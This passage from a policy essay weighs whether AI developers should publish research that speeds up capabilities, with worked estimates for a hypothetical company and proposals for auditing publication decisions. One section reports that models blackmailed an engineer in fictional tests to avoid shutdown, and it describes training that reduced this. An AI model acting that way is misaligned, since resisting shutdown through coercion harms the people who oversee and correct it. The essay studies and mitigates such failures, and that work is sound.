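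Poli and colleagues wrote in their announcement that Hyena "would not have been possible without" earlier advances in long-sequence models, work on long convolutions (the mathematical operation Hyena relies on), and research into how transformers work. They cite three papers for the last of these, including the induction heads paper. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post on whether such papers are too risky to publish, quotes this sentence but omits the first two lines of research, which makes interpretability seem to have contributed a larger share to Hyena than it did.

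A reviewer in 2022 would have found no training method in the induction heads paper, and so no direct gain. The reviewer might have guessed that explaining what attention does well would help people who wanted to replace it. But leaving out the mechanism that inspired the tests would have removed the paper's main finding, so no partial version would have been useful.

The forum post's forecast that designs like H3 were unlikely to become the state of the art looked right at first. Hazy Research, the Stanford group behind H3 and Hyena, reported in *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* (2023) that an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena-type model twenty times its size at recalling earlier information.

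That same month, *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) again used the induction heads task to motivate a state space model that can retain some inputs and discard others. The model generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size and, at 3 billion parameters, matched transformers twice as large.

By 2026, developers were combining attention with layers that need less computation. *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026) cites Qwen3.5, a Chinese model with such a hybrid design. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in these hybrids, the lighter layers help determine what information the attention layers look up. The forecast was therefore too confident, though pure versions of H3 and Hyena did not replace attention. Fu and colleagues' best model was already a hybrid, with two ordinary attention layers.

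It is hard to know how much of this would have happened later without Anthropic's paper. Linear attention and the recall task already existed, and the Stanford group was already working on state space models. The paper may have helped them find the right tests somewhat sooner. Publication still looks right, because a better understanding of how transformers work would outweigh that small speedup.

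Some interpretability research leads to better models more directly. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* attributes many fundamental improvements in models to sustained study of attention. A reviewer should therefore look more closely at an interpretability paper that identifies a specific weakness in a widely used design and shows how to fix it.

### Teaching Claude to explain its choices

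In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes did harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained its own models not to do this.

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that resembled the tests and in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations produced the same improvement as training on about 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests.

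The paper gives the six steps used to make the advice data and several of the prompts from its experiments. In the last step, Claude rewrites each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The rate of bad behaviour was 19% without that step and about 1% with the full procedure.

The 28-fold saving in training data probably amounts to a compute-equivalent gain in general capability of close to 1x. The saving applies to one kind of safety training, which is a small part of the cost of a model, and it doesn't make the model better at mathematics or programming. The method has some commercial value, since customers will trust an agent more if it doesn't blackmail people. The paper also reports that models learn new facts about themselves better from documents than from chat transcripts, which could help developers teach other kinds of knowledge.

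Other developers had the same problem with their models and needed the details to fix it. A developer that read only a summary and left out the rewriting step would have lost most of the benefit. Publishing only a summary would therefore have been a poor compromise, and a reviewer could have seen this from the experiments beforehand.

It was less clear how well the recipe would work elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues hope that other developers will use similar techniques, but warn that details they have not documented may matter. They also have no systematic evidence on whether the methods still work as models become more capable.

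Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* is a harder case. Anthropic had AI agents work on ten alignment failures and released the software that runs this research so other developers could align their own models. A reviewer would want to know how much work it takes to replace the alignment tests with tests of programming ability. If it takes an afternoon, Anthropic has also published a tool for automated capabilities research. It could instead have published the agents' findings and given the software only to other safety teams, though some of those teams work for competitors.

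### A worked example with numbers

Suppose Tarnholt's safety team has trained a model to detect and report its own mistakes during long programming tasks. The model spends less time on attempts that can't succeed, so the method also has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5x. The team estimates a lead time of eight months. It claims that the paper would save safety researchers at other developers three months of work finding mistakes that models hide.

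If progress runs at 9x a year, a 1.5x gain equals 2.2 months of progress. If dangerous capabilities arrive 2.2 months sooner, safety researchers have 2.2 months less to prepare. The reviewer can therefore measure both the harm and the benefit in months of safety work. This measure is crude, but it makes the two comparable.

Neither effect is certain. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the leading developers lack the method and can make it work at their scale, and a 50% chance that they use the part that improves safety. The expected harm is then 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1 months and the expected benefit is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 months. Publication therefore has a net expected benefit of 0.4 months, or about 12 days.

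The table changes one estimate at a time. A positive result favours publication.

| Estimate | Base value | Low value and result | High value and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-equivalent gain | 1.5x | 1.2x: +1.0 months | 2x: −0.4 months |
| Lead time | 8 months | 2 months: +0.4 months | 24 months: +0.4 months |
| Chance that leading developers lack the method and can use it | 50% | 10%: +1.3 months | 90%: −0.5 months |
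| Safety work saved | 3 months | 0.5 months: −0.9 months | 6 months: +1.9 months |
| Chance that they use the safety part | 50% | 20%: −0.5 months | 80%: +1.3 months |

The safety benefit matters most. If the reviewer lowered the team's figure from three months to two, the answer would instead be to withhold the paper. The ranges are invented, but the safety benefit should have a wide one because researchers can't measure months of safety work the way they can measure a compute-equivalent gain, at least at small scale.

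The lead time doesn't change the answer. Both effects last until other developers find the method themselves, so a longer lead time makes the decision more important without favouring either side. Christiano and his critic were arguing over this point.

A paper's safety benefit can outlast the acceleration it causes if other developers would have found the two parts of its method at different times. All of them are looking for more efficient training, but fewer may be looking for ways to make models report their mistakes. Suppose they would have found the efficiency gain in eight months and the safety use in 24. The safety benefit would then last three times as long as the acceleration. If the reviewer weights each effect by how long it lasts, saving three weeks of safety work would be enough to justify publishing a method that accelerates other developers by less than nine weeks.

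Tarnholt could also publish a partial version that explains how to train a model to report mistakes but leaves out the changes that make training more efficient. Suppose readers could still get a gain of 1.1x from it, worth half a month, and it kept 70% of the safety benefit. The expected harm would be about 0.3 months and the expected benefit 1.05, for a net benefit of 0.8 months, twice that of the full paper. The partial version would be the better choice as long as it kept more than about 44% of the safety benefit.

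A delay is less useful here. If Tarnholt waited six months, it would avoid three-quarters of the harm but lose three-quarters of the benefit. That makes sense only if the harm is larger, and in that case Tarnholt should wait the full eight months. The clause that delays large gains by 12 months would not apply to a gain of 1.5x. It would apply if the estimate rose to 2x, and the delay would then be longer than the whole lead time.

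### Why case-by-case judgement goes wrong

A reviewer who asks all six questions will still make mistakes, and will learn from them slowly. A reply to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* points out that very few advances inspired by interpretability last, so each case provides little evidence, but one that did last could have a very large effect. A company that has published fifty papers without visible harm has therefore learned little about the risk of publishing another.

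One remedy is for the company to record each estimate as a range, use the upper end for the gain, and compare the forecasts with what happened two years later. This would delay some papers that turn out to be harmless. The company would also learn more about papers it published than about papers it withheld, since nobody sees what effect a withheld paper would have had.

Another problem is that authors want to publish. In the worked example, the deciding estimate came from the safety team, which would get the credit for the paper. Wanting to publish could lead even an honest team to estimate three months instead of two. Tarnholt's threshold clause already has a second team estimate the gain, and that team could estimate the safety benefit too. But it will know less about the method, and it may be too cautious, because colleagues are more likely to blame it for a paper that helped a competitor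 than for a safety benefit that never happened.

Small effects also add up, even if nobody has split up the work to stay under a threshold. Christiano argued that safety researchers contribute only a small part of overall progress, since they are few and are not trying to speed it up. That may be true, but almost any team can make the same argument about its own work. Suppose Tarnholt publishes ten papers in a year, each with a gain of 1.15x, or about three weeks of progress. Together the gains multiply to 1.15¹⁰, or about 4x, which is more than seven months of progress. If they overlapped as much as the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested together, the total would still be about five months.

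Tarnholt could set a yearly budget for the total acceleration from its papers, for instance three months. Teams would then compete for the budget and might rush to publish in January. An important safety paper finished in November could have to wait because other teams had already used up the budget. The budget would also cover only one company, although papers from all companies advance the frontier.

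Finally, if reviewers first hear that a paper is "alignment" research, they may decide on it without asking how large the gain is. Tarnholt could have someone estimate the gain from the technical description before learning the paper's purpose, and then let the reviewer weigh the safety benefit. Tarnholt would then have to review many more safety papers, most of which pose little risk. One researcher who replied to the forum post thought that significant barriers to publishing were toxic to a young academic field, and that junior researchers already worried far too much about the effects of their first papers.

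Another participant wanted researchers to consider the risk when they choose a project. They argued that general findings about how models work will mostly advance capabilities, because more people work on capabilities and progress there is easier. They therefore thought interpretability researchers should study something specific to alignment, such as what a model values. Others replied that a broad understanding of models may help with problems nobody has noticed yet. A company that followed the advice too strictly would have fewer difficult papers to review, but it might miss the research it will need most.

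## How outsiders could check that a clause is kept

Even if Tarnholt's reviewer answers all six questions honestly, nobody outside the company sees the answers. If Tarnholt wants its clause to reassure competitors, regulators and the public, they need a way to check whether the company follows it.

### What outsiders can see

Publishing a forbidden paper is the easiest breach to detect. If a company has promised not to publish scaling rules and then publishes one, anyone can point this out the same day. Doing so can embarrass the company and perhaps deter it next time, but competitors will already have downloaded the paper.

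Outsiders can't see what a company withholds or why. A company that publishes nothing about training for a year may be holding back five important methods, or it may have found none. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to keep out confidential details that might help other developers move faster. That is close to the reason it gave in 2023 for not publishing capabilities research, and is the clearest recent sign that it still acts on that reason. But a company that cared only about its lead would have removed much the same passages.

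Methods can also leave a company without a paper. An engineer may explain one after a conference talk or in a job interview, a departing employee may take it to a new employer, or the company may share it privately with a partner. If a competitor later trains its models the same way, outsiders can't easily tell a leak from an independent discovery.

### Evidence for each type of clause

An outsider could check Tarnholt's topic ban using only the list of banned topics and the company's publications. Archived copies of the list would show whether Tarnholt gave the promised 90 days' notice of changes. People would disagree about the "main subject" of some papers, but a graduate student could do most of the work in a week. But the ban gave the wrong result for both of Tarnholt's example papers, so a company could comply fully and still do little to slow the frontier.

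The threshold clause is much harder to check from outside. It depends on a method's gain at the scale of Tarnholt's largest training run, and outsiders don't know how large that run was. Once the paper is out, they can repeat its experiments on small models, but a method with a gain of 1.6 there could have a gain of 3 at full scale. They also can't tell when the paper was ready, which is when the 12-month delay begins. An auditor inside the company would need the second team's estimate, the training results behind it and dated drafts of the paper.

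Estimates just below the threshold deserve the closest look. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 shows why, although it concerned a different quantity. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version stated that AI had sped up Anthropic's research by less than a factor of 2, while the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was defensible, but its readers couldn't know how close the estimate was to 2.

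An auditor could check that a review was recorded by reading its file, which should contain an assessment by someone outside the research team and the chief scientist's decision, both dated before publication. This wouldn't require any knowledge of machine learning. Judging the reasoning is harder, since a reviewer who wrote "little effect on other developers" under every paper would still have complied. Outsiders can't see the file, but if Tarnholt printed a record number on each paper, they could identify a breach when a paper on training had no number.

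### Anthropic's reviewers, auditors and staff reports

Anthropic's scaling policy already provides for several checks on the company. None specifically covers publication decisions, but they could with fairly small changes.

Outside reviewers see Risk Reports with only the redactions needed to comply with the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights. They comment publicly on the reports' reasoning and on whether the redactions in the public version are justified. They must keep details such as model architecture confidential, but can otherwise criticise Anthropic freely. A review is mandatory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. GovAI objected that these conditions are narrow, and that Anthropic otherwise sets its own goals, judges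 its own progress and decides what to redact.

Anthropic has sought more reviews than this minimum. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could compare them. The February 2026 report, by contrast, contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal evidence that it only summarised. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have left that evidence out.

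A reviewer of publication decisions could ask what is under a blacked-out passage, but wouldn't think to ask about a withheld method that the report never mentions. To make those decisions checkable, Anthropic would have to add to the report a list of the important training methods it had published or withheld since the previous one, with its reasons.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Lapses that Anthropic itself reported in 2024 suggest what such a review can catch. In one, the company finished a round of evaluations three days late. If Anthropic made a publication clause one of the policy's main procedural commitments, an auditor could just as easily notice a missing publication record or an embargo that ended three days early. But the review deliberately excludes substantive outcomes, so the auditor would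 not assess whether an approved paper should have been published.

Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of its policy, anonymously if they wish, and can choose among several recipients. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect the person who reported from retaliation and update the board every quarter. Since a revision in February 2026, staff can also ask informally whether something might be a violation. Staff reports are probably the best check on methods that leave through talks, hiring or private sharing, because colleagues may witness them. But an employee who thought a talk had revealed too much could not currently point to a rule in the policy that the talk broke.

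As a final check, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Reports and can object if the public version hides too much. They could also judge publication decisions if the reports listed those decisions. But a method that 200 people know about is likely to leak, so the list should name each method and the publication decision without explaining how the method works.

### Evaluators inside the companies

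In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. Their work would include checking that the company keeps its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic acted on this within weeks. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which the company published on October 15, announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. The team has six members, who have company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

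Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic can't veto what the independent researchers publish. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

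Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, for which Anthropic had the broader right to redact. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent just over 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They saw estimates of algorithmic progress, which are close to what an auditor would need for a threshold clause, but could not describe them publicly. An evaluator can evidently get the right kind of information, but the public then has to rely on the evaluator's judgement.

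Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR, which had not yet reached a conclusion, disclosed the change. Tarnholt's auditor would need at least the same right to disclose, and preferably a contract that prevented the company from cancelling part of an audit already under way.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September. Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though Apollo Research can say when OpenAI has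 declined to confirm something. This restriction would matter a lot for a publication clause, because assessors are more likely to learn from a conversation than from a document that a method was disclosed in a job interview.

OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they don't cover papers. Anthropic's evaluators have a broader task, which could include checking a publication clause if the company adopted one as a safety commitment. Anthropic's 2023 statement about capabilities research is probably too vague to verify.

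Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, so testing a finished model is not enough. When a company is deciding whether to publish research, there may be no model to test. Evaluators would therefore need to see drafts and the reviewers' notes, ideally before publication, so they could warn the company in time to prevent a breach.

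### A sealed log of decisions

A company could also allow a check that doesn't require a permanent team. Suppose Tarnholt keeps a dated log of every decision to publish, delay or withhold research on training. Each entry lists the paper, the people who decided, the estimated gain and the reasons for the decision.

To show that it hasn't rewritten the log, Tarnholt can use a cryptographic hash, a procedure that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the text gives a different string, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find another text that gives the same one. Tarnholt publishes each entry's string on the day of the decision but keeps the entry private. A year later, an auditor computes the string again from the entry. If the two strings match, the entry has not changed since the first string was published.

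Tarnholt should add random characters to each entry before computing the string. Otherwise a competitor could guess a short entry, compute its string and see whether the guess was right. Each entry should also contain the previous entry's string, so that Tarnholt can't quietly remove an entry from the middle of the log.

The auditor should choose which entries to read, and only after the strings are public. If Tarnholt chose the entries, or knew the choice in advance, it could take more care with those files. The auditor reads the entries and the papers behind them under a confidentiality agreement, then publishes how many entries it sampled, how many decisions were wrong and, in general terms, what was wrong with them.

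Suppose a tenth of the logged decisions are wrong and the auditor recognises every error. Each randomly chosen record then has a 0.9 chance of being correct, and the chance that 30 records are all correct is 0.9^30, or about 4%. The auditor therefore finds at least one error with probability

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96.

The table gives the result for other error rates, assuming that the log is much longer than the sample.

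| Share of decisions that are wrong | Chance of finding an error in 30 records | Chance in 100 records | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 99% | 59 |
| 2% | 45% | 87% | 149 |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 299 |

A sample of 30 in which an auditor finds no errors is good evidence against frequent errors but weak evidence against occasional ones, and it is weaker still if the auditor misses some. An auditor who recognises only half of the errors has a 79% chance of finding at least one when the error rate is 10%, the same chance a perfect auditor has when the rate is 5%.

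Occasional errors matter because a few methods probably account for most of the progress. Suppose the log has 200 entries, and the only wrong decision was to publish the one method that could advance the frontier. A random sample of 30 has a 15% chance of including it. The auditor should therefore read every entry whose estimated gain could plausibly exceed the threshold, and take a random sample of the rest. The sample is still necessary because a team that wanted to get an important paper past the auditor would record a low gain.

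### Decisions that never reach the log

These probabilities apply only to decisions in the log. If Tarnholt correctly records 200 routine decisions but privately tells a business partner about its best method and doesn't record it, a checker would find nothing wrong in the sample, or even in all 200 records. The hash proves that an entry existed on a certain date and hasn't changed since, but not that the entry is true or that the log is complete.

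The auditor can find some missing entries by comparing the log with evidence from elsewhere. Every paper, talk or code release on training by Tarnholt's staff should have an entry, and the auditor can find these publications in public sources. For withheld methods, the auditor could look for changes to the training code that saved a lot of compute, then ask who decided what to do with each one. Anthropic's plan to keep central logs of all critical AI development would make this search easier. Private conversations leave no comparable record, so the auditor would have to depend on staff willing to speak up.

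### Independence and trade secrets

An auditor that needs a company's permission to audit it has a reason to soften its criticism. METR took no payment for its November assessment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens for using its models. METR has also received access and tokens from other AI companies. Bot Mutiny notes that one member of the assessment team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships there. Anthropic still selects the reviewers, though the Trust must approve them.

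So far, access doesn't seem to have made METR timid. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. METR also has its own money, including commitments of around $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

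Auditing publication decisions would require a different expertise, because the auditor has to estimate what a method would do in a competitor's largest training run. Many of the people who can make that estimate are employed by the competitors. Hiring one of them as an auditor would reveal the method to the companies Tarnholt was withholding it from.

An auditor who worked for several companies would also know many of the industry's best unpublished methods and so would be an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits the most sensitive to the researchers directly involved, who use code names. Even so, in 2026 attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Tarnholt's auditor should read withheld papers on the company's own machines and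 take away only conclusions.

### The cost of a false accusation

Auditors can also object to correct decisions. Suppose an auditor mistakenly objects to 5% of them. If all of Tarnholt's decisions were correct, the chance of at least one mistaken objection in a sample of 30 would be 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. If a tenth of the decisions were wrong and the auditor caught every error in the sample, 30 records would produce on average 3 justified objections and 1.35 mistaken ones, so almost a third of the objections would be mistaken.

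Tarnholt would find a public accusation hard to answer. To defend its estimate of a method's gain, it might have to reveal the method or the size of its largest training run. If it said nothing, people would probably assume it was guilty. Companies that expected such accusations might refuse audits, or write vaguer records that gave an auditor less to object to.

The auditor should therefore raise objections privately first and let a second expert examine them under the same confidentiality agreement. A fixed deadline for publishing the result would keep the company from using this step to delay it indefinitely. Outsiders without access should be even more cautious. A competitor's use of a method like Tarnholt's is poor evidence of a leak on its own, because several groups are often close to the same idea.

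### What public ratings reward

Some ratings of AI companies reward the opposite of publication restraint. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University started in 2023, gave companies points for disclosing how they built their models, including the stages of training and the objective of each stage. A company that published a detailed recipe, like DeepSeek's for R1, would score higher than if it had withheld it. Because the index measures transparency, a high score is not evidence of restraint.

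The Future of Life Institute's safety grades take published safety research into account, and a company can score well on that part while withholding its capabilities research. Papers that serve both purposes are harder to judge. For example, Tarnholt could earn credit for its step-checking paper as safety research even though the method would also give competitors a gain of 3.

A rating of restraint would be better based on whether a company has a publication clause, posts the hashes of its decisions and lets an auditor choose the sample than on how few papers on training it publishes. If the rating rewarded publishing few papers, a company with no research staff would get the top score. The rating could also include the auditor's findings, but a company with a few errors should still score higher than one that allows no audit. Otherwise, refusing an audit would be the safest way to protect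 a good score.
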